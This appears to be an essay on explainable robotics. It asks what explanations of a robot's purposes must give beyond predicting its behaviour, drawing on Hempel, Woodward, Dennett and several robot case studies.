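# What explanations of a robot's purposes and plans must provide beyond predicting its behaviour

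## What is being claimed about explaining a robot's purposes?

Explainable robotics studies how a robot, or the people responsible for it, can answer questions about its behaviour. Some of those questions are about purpose: what the robot is trying to achieve, and how its current action serves that goal. Suppose a household robot drives to one corner of a room and begins to search, and its owner asks why. One answer is that it is looking for the ball. A fuller answer adds that the robot would have looked in the opposite corner if the owner had put the ball there. The remark about the opposite corner comes from *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021), an article on the standards that explanations should meet when a robot works among people. In the same few lines, *Explaining in Time* makes three claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

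Arnold and colleagues begin by conceding that successful prediction may be all anyone needs within a single task. They grant that a person can predict a system well without any explanation of how it works inside, and without knowing whether the objectives people ascribe to it appear anywhere in its code. For example, an owner who has watched the robot fetch the ball every evening may know exactly when it will turn towards the corner, and can keep out of its way, without knowing how it chooses that corner.

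They set a stricter requirement for explanation. Where people need explanations to keep coordinating with a robot, an explanation must represent the robot's plans or purposes in a way that "maps onto its internal operation". If the explanation is "it is looking for the ball", something inside the robot must correspond to the ball as the thing sought, and must help cause the robot to go to the corner. They worry that an explanation without this connection could be a convincing deception. They do not settle how detailed the connection must be, though late in the article they ask how much of a robot's architecture an explanation needs to mention.

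The remaining claim is that an explanation of purpose relates the present task to other tasks and situations. The sentence about the ball does this by describing a hypothetical situation in which the ball is somewhere else. From it, the owner learns that the robot's route depends on where the ball is, not on a fixed tendency to go to that corner. This claim is worded less strongly than the one about the mapping, since an explanation "must" have the mapping, whereas an explanation of purpose "can provide orientation" to what the robot would do elsewhere.

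### Goals, plans and policies in one household robot

An imaginary robot whose owner has told it to tidy the living room can illustrate the recurring terms. Its goal, or purpose, is the outcome its behaviour is directed at, which here is having the toys in the basket. If its wheels also flatten the rug, that is a side effect and not part of its purpose. Its plan is an ordered set of steps, each with a role in reaching the goal: find the ball, pick it up, carry it to the basket, let go. A planner is the component that works out such steps. A policy is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from data, that determines the robot's next action from its present situation. For instance, a policy might map a camera image of a ball near the gripper to a small movement of the arm. The robot's internal operation is all the states and processes in it that produce its behaviour, including the planner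 and the policy.

Present-day robots often separate the planner from the policy. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of household robots that can also operate smart-home devices, the planner is a neural network that handles images and text. Every five seconds of simulated time, it receives the owner's instruction, pictures from the robot's head and wrist cameras, the elapsed time and a memory of its past subtasks. It then issues a new physical subtask, continues the current one, waits, ends the episode, or sends a command to a device's software. Between those choices, the policy carries out the current subtask, using a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Explaining why this robot went to the kitchen therefore requires examining a different component than explaining why its arm swung left. The procedure also doesn't require a complete list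 of future steps, so a robot can have a planner without storing a full plan anywhere.

A prediction here means a correct expectation of what the robot will do, however someone arrived at it. An explanation answers a why-question by stating what the behaviour depended on. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller follows the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger in defining a why-question as a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it, which presupposes the fact it asks about. For example, "Why did you search the corner?" presupposes that the robot searched the corner.

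A contrastive question also names an alternative, which philosophers call the foil. In "why did you search the corner rather than under the sofa?", the foil is searching under the sofa. Miller separates such questions, where the foil is incompatible with what happened, from comparisons between two occasions, such as why the robot searched the corner today and under the sofa yesterday. Both of those searches happened, so the answer must come from some difference between the two days.

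The person asking often leaves the foil unstated, and the right answer depends on it. Miller's earlier review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer for someone wondering why she did not leave the door shut, but a poor one for someone wondering why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action equally well.

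A counterfactual question asks what the robot would have done if some circumstance had been different, as in "where would you have looked if I had left the ball by the door?" A contrastive question names a different outcome and asks why it did not come about, as in "why this corner and not that one?" The two are easy to confuse because both involve something that did not happen, and answering the question about the ball can also help someone who was really puzzled about the choice of corner. Arnold and colleagues built a program that handles both kinds of question in a simulated shop, ShopWorld.

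### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold and colleagues want explanations of social robots to cover more than purpose. They also ask for a causal account of how the robot came to act as it did, including both its internal processes and the picture of its surroundings on which it acted. For example, a robot might drop a cup because its gripper failed or because it wrongly believed someone had told it to. These are different actions, even though the fall looks the same. The third element, which they call justificatory, is an account of which norms or social constraints the system took into account. Their example is a robot with a low battery that stays where it is because a child is blocking the charging station. An explanation that left out the child would show only a failure to recharge. They add that citing a norm in this way describes why the action occurred but does not excuse the robot,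 and that it is legitimate only if the norm really guided the system.

Arnold and colleagues' main illustration is a patrol robot near Los Angeles. They describe the setting as a boardwalk, but the press report and the manufacturer both place the robot in Salt Lake Park, in Huntington Park. According to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which relays an NBC News story, a fight broke out in the car park and a bystander pressed the robot's emergency button several times. The robot, which had the word "POLICE" on its body, asked her to step aside and continued along its preset path, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. Someone else had to phone the emergency number. The button's calls went to Knightscope, the company that makes the robot, because nobody had yet connected the button to the police department. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington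 Park?* (2020) does not mention the fight and describes the button as an immediate line to police dispatchers, so the connection may have changed by then.

Arnold and colleagues imagine the bystander asking the robot, "Why won't you call the police?" A causal answer would trace where the signal from the button went and why it had no effect on the robot's route. An answer in terms of purpose would state the robot's role, which is to patrol and remind people about litter, not to break up fights or summon help. The robot might also cite a rule it follows, perhaps one against leaving the pavement for the sand, and it might add the counterfactual point that only an authorised city official could redirect it. These are suggestions for what such a robot might say, and Arnold and colleagues do not report them as facts about the Knightscope machine. Each suggestion can also be checked. "Only an official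 can redirect me" is false if the robot has no channel through which an official could do so, even if it calms the person who hears it.

Arnold and colleagues emphasize that the bystander first needed the police, and quickly. A person in the street cannot wait for an audit of the robot's software, and the paper suggests that the robot could have stated its role before anyone asked.

In a second case, a robot's purpose conflicted with a norm. A delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped at a street corner to wait for the crossing light, as its makers intended, and blocked the only lowered kerb that a student in a wheelchair could use to get off the road. The robot's purpose was clear, but it had no representation of a norm against blocking people, so no truthful explanation of its behaviour could have cited one. The company responded by changing the map.

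### Where prediction is enough

Arnold and colleagues accept that for some coordinated tasks, being able to predict the robot may matter more in practice than having an explanation. People walking down a corridor adjust to one another without speaking, and a robot avoiding obstacles in the same corridor doesn't need to explain each turn. A Mars rover might not need to explain itself at all when the engineers who run it already understand its decision-making in detail. But Arnold and colleagues object to calling predictability an alternative kind of explanation. When people need only to predict a robot, explanation is less of a priority in that setting. The claims about mapping and about other situations apply where someone needs an explanation, which depends a good deal on who is asking.

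### Who asks, and what they need to know

The owner of a household robot is the most familiar case, and there is some evidence on what owners would ask. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown short videos and written reports of robots doing chores. About a tenth were why-questions, and 28 per cent of those named an explicit alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" Only 16 questions asked outright what goal the robot was pursuing. Participants also rated the importance of their own questions from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, many of them of the form "what happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", rated highest, with an estimated average of 4.01. Why-questions rated second lowest, at 3.58. Many participants wanted to know about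 situations that the video had not shown. They had only just seen these robots for the first time, on a screen, and people who live with one may ask different things.

Engineers have tried to write needs of this kind into a standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft from the engineering association IEEE that grades the transparency of autonomous systems separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?" Neither is compulsory, and in a worked example a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners decides against both because the machine has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

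A bystander has less time than an owner and usually no access to the robot afterwards. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) points out that explanations produced after the event can serve operators, developers and courts, but generally not someone who passes a robot on the pavement. That person needs a short explanation while the robot is acting. For a hospital delivery robot in a crowded hallway, Arnold and colleagues propose stating only the destination, "This is for the fourth floor."

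A co-worker has to plan around the robot, so they need to know how its present action fits into what comes next and what has changed. Hospital staff who hear "The third floor needs it first" can rearrange their own work. A remote operator may need to review a past decision. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the example of a rover that patrols a radioactive waste store and takes readings at set points. The rover was heading for point B but went to point C, and the operator asks why. In their design, which they had not yet built, a decision-making program holds explicit beliefs and chooses among prewritten plans, and a second component records which belief triggered which plan. The answer, taken from that record, is that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and the rover must not hit obstacles.

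The engineer who maintains or certifies a robot wants to know about its faults and limits, including behaviour that has never occurred. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, a nuclear inspector asks the same rover, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" Because the answer can't be found in past events, the explaining component passes the instruction to the decision-making program as a dry run and reports what blocks it, in this case a rule about how close the rover may come to a storage drum.

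An accident investigator has to explain what a robot did after the fact, and there may be no witnesses. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot does not raise the alarm. A paramedic finds the robot moving about the flat, apparently without aim. The investigators have to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They learn part of this from testimony and much of the rest from the robot's log, which shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the flat's sensors and had been asking aloud for help with the connection. The camera and navigation data were also faulty, which the investigators trace to a cleaner who had wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week. To decide whether one event helped to cause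 another, they apply a counterfactual test, asking whether the second would still have happened without the first.

A log of movements and sensor readings would not be enough for every accident investigation. For investigators, the draft IEEE standard requires a robot to record its high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons for them at level 4. Its drafters note that recording reasons requires access to processes inside the control system that a robot's software interface does not normally expose.

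## Why is predicting a robot not the same as explaining it?

Suppose a vacuum robot has started in the kitchen on each of the last hundred evenings, and its owner has a log of every round. If a guest asks why she expects it in the kitchen at seven tonight, she can show him the log, but the log doesn't explain why the robot starts there. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Hempel separated these two uses of "why". We can ask for reasons to believe that something is so, or we can accept that it is so and ask for an explanation. But Hempel had also argued that explanation and prediction share a single logical structure. If he was right, the contrast that Arnold and colleagues draw between predicting a robot and explaining it would mostly be a difference in timing.

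### The deductive-nomological model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, E, is a sentence describing what happened. Its premises are statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. E must follow deductively from the premises, the deduction must require at least one law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomos" is Greek for law). In Hempel and Oppenheim's first example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the column drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass.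 The drop and the rise both follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

A robot's return to its charging dock seems to fit the same pattern. Its battery was at 14 per cent, and every robot running this software returns to its dock when its battery falls below 15 per cent, so this one returned. The argument has the right form, although the generalisation about the software is hardly a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports that philosophers still disagree about what makes a generalisation a law.

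The same argument would have served as a prediction if someone had made it before the robot turned round. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that the difference between explaining and predicting is only "of a pragmatic character", meaning that it depends on what people already know when they make the argument. They add that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have supported a prediction, had they been known in time.

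Hempel and Oppenheim argue that a desire for a goal and a belief about how to reach it determine a person's purposive action, and that both are present before the action. They are answering critics who held that purposive behaviour needs a special kind of explanation because the goal lies in the future. They reply that the future event cannot determine the action, since the person may never reach the goal. The counterparts in a robot might be a stored instruction to fetch a ball and a map entry that puts the ball in the corner. Hempel and Oppenheim also warn that it is easy to make up a motive after the event. An owner who decides that her vacuum robot left the room "to get away from the cat" has explained nothing unless the claim can be tested and there is some general connection between cats and the robot's movements.

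In 1965 Hempel divided the thesis that explanation and prediction share a structure, often called the symmetry thesis, into two parts. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

### Predictions that do not explain

The best-known objection to the second part involves a flagpole. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ on level ground. If the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 metres long, and this calculation explains why. Anyone who measures the shadow can use the same law and true premises to deduce that the pole is 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that height. Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*,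 credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and gives the natural diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

Suppose a robot puts plates on a shelf and always stops its gripper 5 centimetres above the surface. If the shelf is at 120 centimetres, the gripper stops at 125. A person who can see only the gripper can work out the shelf's height, but the gripper's position doesn't explain that height, because whoever put up the shelf chose it.

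In another standard case, a falling barometer allows people to predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Many robots have similar indicators. Suppose a delivery robot's amber light comes on one second before every left turn. Pedestrians can use the light to predict these turns, but it doesn't make the robot turn. The planner chooses the turn and sends one signal to the light and another to the wheels.

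The vacuum robot's log is closest to an example Hempel discusses, a long list of coin tosses. The list may be a good basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next series, but it does not explain that proportion. Cases like this make him hesitate about the second part of the thesis. On some theories of probability, the inference from past tosses to future ones depends on an unstated statistical law about the coin, and this law might provide some explanation. The owner could similarly add the generalisation "this robot always starts in the kitchen". She would then have a valid argument for tonight's behaviour, but still no answer for her guest. Bromberger's example of a live oak, which Salmon recounts, shows why. If someone asks why this live oak keeps its leaves in winter, the reply "All live oaks do!" corrects the idea that this tree is unusual, but does not explain what keeps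 the leaves on.

A valid argument can also contain an irrelevant premise. In Salmon's example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Salmon wrote that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Similarly, if a family always says "please" when starting the vacuum robot, the rule that the robot starts whenever someone presses the button and says "please" is true. A family that relies on this rule will predict every start correctly but be wrong about what the robot responds to.

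### Explanations that could not have been predictions

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the first part of the thesis with examples of events that people can explain but could not have predicted. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so untreated syphilis seems to explain why a patient has it. But according to Salmon, only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the better prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

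Suppose a robot arm's controller restarts only when the battery voltage dips, but most dips don't cause a restart. One evening the voltage dips, the controller restarts and the arm drops a plate. The voltage dip seems a good explanation, even though an engineer watching the voltage would have predicted no restart.

Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not yet an explanation. Nobody can win the Irish sweepstakes without buying a ticket, but buying a ticket doesn't explain winning. He thought a fuller explanation would mention a further condition that separates the cases where the outcome occurs from those where it doesn't. For example, strong ultraviolet light gives skin cancer to only some of the people exposed to it, perhaps because they are especially sensitive, and a test for that sensitivity would make prediction possible. Whether Hempel's reply succeeds for the robot depends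 on the question. The dip is a good answer if the owner wants to know why the controller restarted tonight and not last night, when the voltage was steady. But to learn why it restarted during this dip and not during the previous ten, she needs the further condition.

In another of Scriven's cases, a bridge collapses, and investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage and find metal fatigue. They know that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down only because the bridge came down. In another, a man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. People may have known that he was jealous, but they learn only from the killing that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing, because the event itself is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises. He denies that these cases refute him, because he claimed only that people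 could have predicted the event if they had known the premises in time, and here they did not.

This reply seems right to me for robots, though whether someone can predict a robot depends on what they know about it. Imagine a hospital robot instructed to deliver medicine quickly and to stay off wet floors. One day it crosses a wet floor. Nurses can explain this by saying that the urgency of the delivery outweighed the rule about floors, but they learned that it did only by watching the robot cross. An engineer who had read the relative weights of the two instructions in the software could have predicted the crossing.

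Salmon thinks that Hempel's first claim is close to trivial for strictly deductive explanations, since their conclusions follow from their premises by definition. But he finds the paresis case "quite telling" once the thesis also covers statistical explanations. The flagpole and the barometer are more serious problems for Hempel, because in those cases the predictor has true premises, a sound argument and unlimited time. One could keep Hempel's requirement that the event was to be expected and add to it, or give up the idea that the point of explaining an event is to show that it was to be expected.

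### Woodward's account of explanation and intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation identifies what an outcome depends on, and so allows someone to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A pole's height explains the length of its shadow because a shorter pole would have cast a shorter shadow. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, because changing the shadow, for instance by shining a lamp on part of it, would not change the pole's height.

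Everything depends on what kind of change counts. In ordinary conditions, a shorter shadow at the same hour does go with a shorter pole, so it's not enough to ask what else is different when the shadow is different. Woodward therefore defines the change as an intervention. Let X be the possible cause and Y the outcome. A change I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

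1. I causes X to take some value.
2. While I is setting X, the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route not passing through X.

X is a cause of Y if, in some circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

The delivery robot's amber light illustrates the conditions. To find out whether the light makes the robot turn, a technician could disconnect the bulb from the planner and switch it on and off by hand, at times chosen by coin toss. If the robot's turns stay the same, the light doesn't cause them. Only making the bulb brighter while the planner still switches it would violate the second condition. Cutting the power to the whole robot would violate the third, because it would stop the wheels directly as well as putting out the light. Switching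 the light off only when the robot is in its dock would violate the fourth, because being docked is itself a reason why the robot doesn't turn.

Nobody has to perform the intervention, or even be able to, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen under it. Hempel came close to this idea in a discussion of measles. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are an early symptom and reliably indicate that the rest of the disease will follow. Hempel suggests that injecting a little of the virus locally might produce the spots without the disease. For him, this would show that "spots are always followed by measles" is not a true law. On Woodward's account, the injection matters because it would change the spots without changing what comes after them.

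Woodward's definition uses the word "cause" several times, so it can't reduce causation to something simpler. Hempel and other early defenders of the deductive-nomological model wanted such a reduction, and by their standards the definition is circular. Woodward accepts that it is not a reduction, but answers that a person can use it to find out whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, since the four conditions concern other causal connections. The technician needs to know in advance how the bulb is wired, but not whether the light steers the robot.

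Generalisations also have to meet a weaker requirement on this account than on Hempel's. They must continue to hold under some interventions, but they don't need to be universal. This suits robots, whose regularities usually last only until the next software update. "It goes first to whichever room has the most dirt" can explain tonight's route if moving the dirt would have changed the route, even if the rule fails when the battery is low.

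The owner's log doesn't show why the robot starts in the kitchen. Its timetable may list the kitchen first, the kitchen may be nearest the dock, or the robot may detect crumbs there because the family cooks every evening. A hundred identical evenings are consistent with all three explanations, but only the third implies that the robot would have started in the hall if the crumbs had been there.

### Predictable and legible motion

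Roboticists draw a related distinction between inferring a robot's motion from its goal and inferring its goal from its motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the robot's goal, and legible if it allows the observer to infer the goal quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. Let G be the goal and ξ the robot's path. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent inefficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. The probability of a path towards a known goal then falls exponentially as its cost rises:

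P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]).

The most predictable path is the cheapest one. For legibility, the observer has seen only the part of the path from the start S to the present position Q, and uses Bayes' rule to compare the possible goals:

P(G | ξ from S to Q) ∝ P(ξ from S to Q | G) × P(G).

A motion is more legible the sooner this probability becomes high for the true goal. To score a whole motion, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) averages the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part.

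Suppose a green cup and a red cup stand side by side, with the green one on the right, and a robot is reaching for the green cup. A direct reach is more predictable, but for much of the way it looks like a reach for either cup. A reach that first swings out to the right is less predictable but makes the goal much clearer. To use invented numbers, say the first half of the direct reach has probability 0.30 if the goal is green and 0.25 if it is red, while the first half of the wide reach has probability 0.10 if the goal is green and 0.01 if it is red. If both cups are equally likely beforehand, seeing the first half of the direct reach makes green about 55 per cent likely (0.30/0.55), while seeing the first half of the wide reach makes it about 91 per cent likely (0.10/0.11).

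Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict. A robot can trade predictability for legibility only up to a point. In tests with novice users, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating a robot's motion made it more legible at first, but further exaggeration confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that even a robot with a clear goal may move unpredictably, jittering or abruptly changing its route.

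Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal as well as its next movement. The motion is evidence for the goal, and the goal helps to explain the motion, though it may not explain all of it. "To pick up the green cup" explains why the hand did not go to the red one. It is a poor answer to "why did you swing out so far?", because a robot with the same goal and no red cup nearby would have reached straight ahead. The swing also depends on the red cup and on a planning method that takes an observer into account.

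### Would perfect prediction leave anything to explain?

A defender of prediction can say that the owner's log is simply too short. If she had a correct prediction for every possible situation, she could answer every what-if question, such as where the robot would start if there were crumbs in the hall, its battery were flat or the kitchen door were shut. By Woodward's standard, she would then seem to have the explanation.

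I think this objection is partly right, but how far it succeeds depends on which situations "every" includes. If it means every situation that arises without anyone interfering, perfect prediction is not enough. Suppose a bell, a robot and a hall lamp in a house are always on or off together, apart from occasional failures. The bell may wake the robot, which then switches on the lamp, or the robot may wake by itself and switch on both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a chain of causes and a common cause can produce exactly the same statistical relations. A record of which things were on in each minute could therefore support equally good predictions under either arrangement, so someone has to ring the bell by hand to find out which is true.

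Suppose instead that "every situation" includes all the ways in which people could rearrange the robot's surroundings and instructions. The owner would then know a great deal about what its behaviour depends on. If she knows that moving the crumbs would have changed where the robot went, she can explain why it went to the kitchen, even if she has never opened its case. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that prediction and explanation have nothing in common. The complete list of outcomes would contain the information she needs, but she would still have to pick out the relevant comparisons to learn that the crumbs matter and the colour of the walls doesn't.

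She would not know how the robot produces the behaviour. Two vacuum robots might take identical routes in every home, even though one scores each room by weighing dirt against distance and the other looks up a stored route for each situation. "It went to the kitchen because the dirt there outweighed the distance" is true only of the first robot. An engineer could change that robot's routes in many homes at once by halving the weight on dirt, but the second robot has no such weight. If the defender adds predictions for every change to the robot's internal parts, the owner could tell the two apart, but her predictions would then include the facts about internal operation that the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

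Three people might know the vacuum robot in different ways. The owner with her log can predict what it will do at one task in one house, as long as the household's habits don't change. A tester who has run it in thousands of homes can predict what it will do across tasks and layouts, and say what difference a closed door or a pile of crumbs would make. An engineer who knows how it scores rooms can say what would happen if a sensor failed or someone changed the scoring. But if the engineer doesn't know that the family cooks at six, she may still be worse than the owner at guessing where the robot will go tonight.

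Explaining the route by a purpose also raises the question of what the robot would have done with a different goal. If it went to the kitchen to remove crumbs, then giving it a different goal should have changed what it did, even with the same crumbs on the same floor. Testing this by intervention requires something in the robot or its instructions that sets the goal and that someone could change without changing anything else.

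## What makes it true that a robot has a purpose?

An owner who says her robot went to the corner to find the ball may be right or wrong, so some fact must determine which. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what that fact is. It might be how the robot corrects its movements, how well people can predict it by treating it as a rational agent, how it came to behave as it does, or a goal stored inside it. These answers give the same result for a person fetching a ball, but different results for thermostats, simple robots and some trained neural networks.

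### Behaviour steered by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to define purpose by what a thing does, leaving aside its internal structure. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the positions of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit that this is vague, and pick out a narrower class, teleological behaviour, which is controlled by negative feedback. The gap between the thing's present state and the goal keeps correcting what it does. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, because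 its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. A gun doesn't qualify either, because nothing in its own working directs it at a target, though someone may use it for a purpose.

As in Hempel and Oppenheim's account of purposive action, the cause comes before the result, because the torpedo's steering depends on its current error. The definition also allows purposive movements to fail. If a machine that follows a moving light corrects itself too strongly, it swings further each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes increasingly as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The movement still has a goal even though the patient spills the water.

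A thermostat passes this test, and so does a household robot that watches the ball and adjusts its grip. But suppose the owner has taken the ball away to wash it, and the robot searches the corner anyway. "It is looking for the ball" seems as true as it was when the ball was there, yet the robot can't be receiving any signals from the ball. If we say instead that the robot is correcting its position relative to the corner, then the corner becomes the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues do allow for purposeful behaviour without continuous feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog to correct, but in that case there is a real fly in front of the frog.

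Feedback can also leave the goal unclear. If someone puts a lamp under a thermostat, the thermostat will keep its sensor near the chosen temperature while the room gets cold. Whether it is succeeding depends on whether its goal is to regulate the temperature of the sensor or of the room, and it makes the same corrections either way. Rosenblueth and colleagues leave the choice between these goals to the observer's interpretation.

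### The intentional stance and real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), Daniel Dennett defends an account that gives the observer's interpretation a much larger role. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance towards a robot treats it as a rational agent. She works out what the robot ought to believe, given what it can sense, and what it ought to want, given its situation, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, an owner might expect the robot to look behind the sofa next because it "wants" the ball and has "seen" that the corner is empty. She could instead predict its behaviour from the physics of its parts (the physical stance) or from the way its makers designed it to work (the design stance).

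Dennett holds that if people can predict a system reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, it really has those beliefs and goals. The obvious objection is that this makes purposes useful fictions. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by taking an object apart either. One critic replied that centres of gravity are only handy simplifications, while another insisted that they are real, so the comparison did little to settle whether purposes are fictions.

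Dennett later replied that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black squares with a few stray dots, a shorter description is enough, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, with the following exceptions". As the number of stray dots increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the full list.

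He extends the test to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. In principle, someone could arrange an enormous number of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict what the cells will do by applying the rule to trillions of them over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes far less work but is riskier, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. The same could be true of a vacuum robot, whose motor currents over one evening might make a record of millions of numbers. The record contains a real pattern if someone can reconstruct much of it from a list of where the dirt was and the statement that the robot goes to the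 dirtiest room it can reach.

This answers the charge of fiction, since the length of the description doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. But it permits more than one interpretation. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman differently. Each predicts her well over the long run, each is sometimes wrong where the other is right, and each attributes the errors to noise. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has her real beliefs right. He takes the same view of machines. Two people might agree on everything a device will do and still disagree about which of its actions are errors, with no fact to settle the disagreement.

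This result is a problem for explanation. Suppose two accounts predict a vacuum robot's behaviour equally well, but one says that it goes to the kitchen to remove crumbs and the other that it goes there to stay near its dock. An owner who asks why it went there wants to know which account is true. Engineers may be able to find out by changing the robot's software, but for Dennett this would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design stance.

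### The blue-minimizing robot

A purpose can also fit a robot's behaviour well for a long time and then stop fitting it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and measures the colour of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the place that looked blue, and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue objects. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with blue dye. In an ordinary setting, assuming that the robot aims to destroy blue objects would predict nearly every shot.

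Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits the robot with a colour-inverting lens, it shoots yellow things instead. It does not resist the person fitting the lens or correct for the change afterwards. Alexander also imagines giving it a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaching that module how holograms work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because nothing connects the module's knowledge to the laser.

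One could repair the description by saying that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means adding complications to a curve until it passes through every point. He concludes that the robot carries out its program and isn't minimising anything. The goal belonged to the people who had it built.

A defender of the intentional stance could reply that holograms are rare, so the robot's shots at them are noise in a real pattern. That may be acceptable for prediction, but "it fired in order to get rid of something blue" would still lead people to expect the wrong thing in the room with the projector. The defender could also reply that the robot never deserved the description, because a purpose should predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. A contributor to the online discussion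 *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* accepts that one could require this, but points out that a model meant to work in new situations should follow the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. The stance then depends on how the robot works internally.

Dennett himself supplies a way to test the attribution. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw larger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the colour of the letters would matter less than changing whether passers-by can understand them. So what people believe about the sign affects what they do. If we keep the laser robot's camera reading the same but change whether there is a blue object to destroy, the robot fires either way. By this test, its shots depend on the reading and not on whether they would reduce the amount of blue.

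### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett holds that an intentional account of behaviour, which cites wants and beliefs, is false if a single mechanical account covers all the same behaviour. His first example is a thermostat whose switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. That generalisation doesn't mention a goal, but it covers all the behaviour that someone might explain by saying the thermostat "wants" the room to be at about 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing its switch will bring this about.

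His unity condition states what more is necessary. A system genuinely has a goal only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

1. One intentional account covers the whole class. There is a kind of goal, G, such that each time the system acted as it did because it took this to be the way to get G.
2. No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

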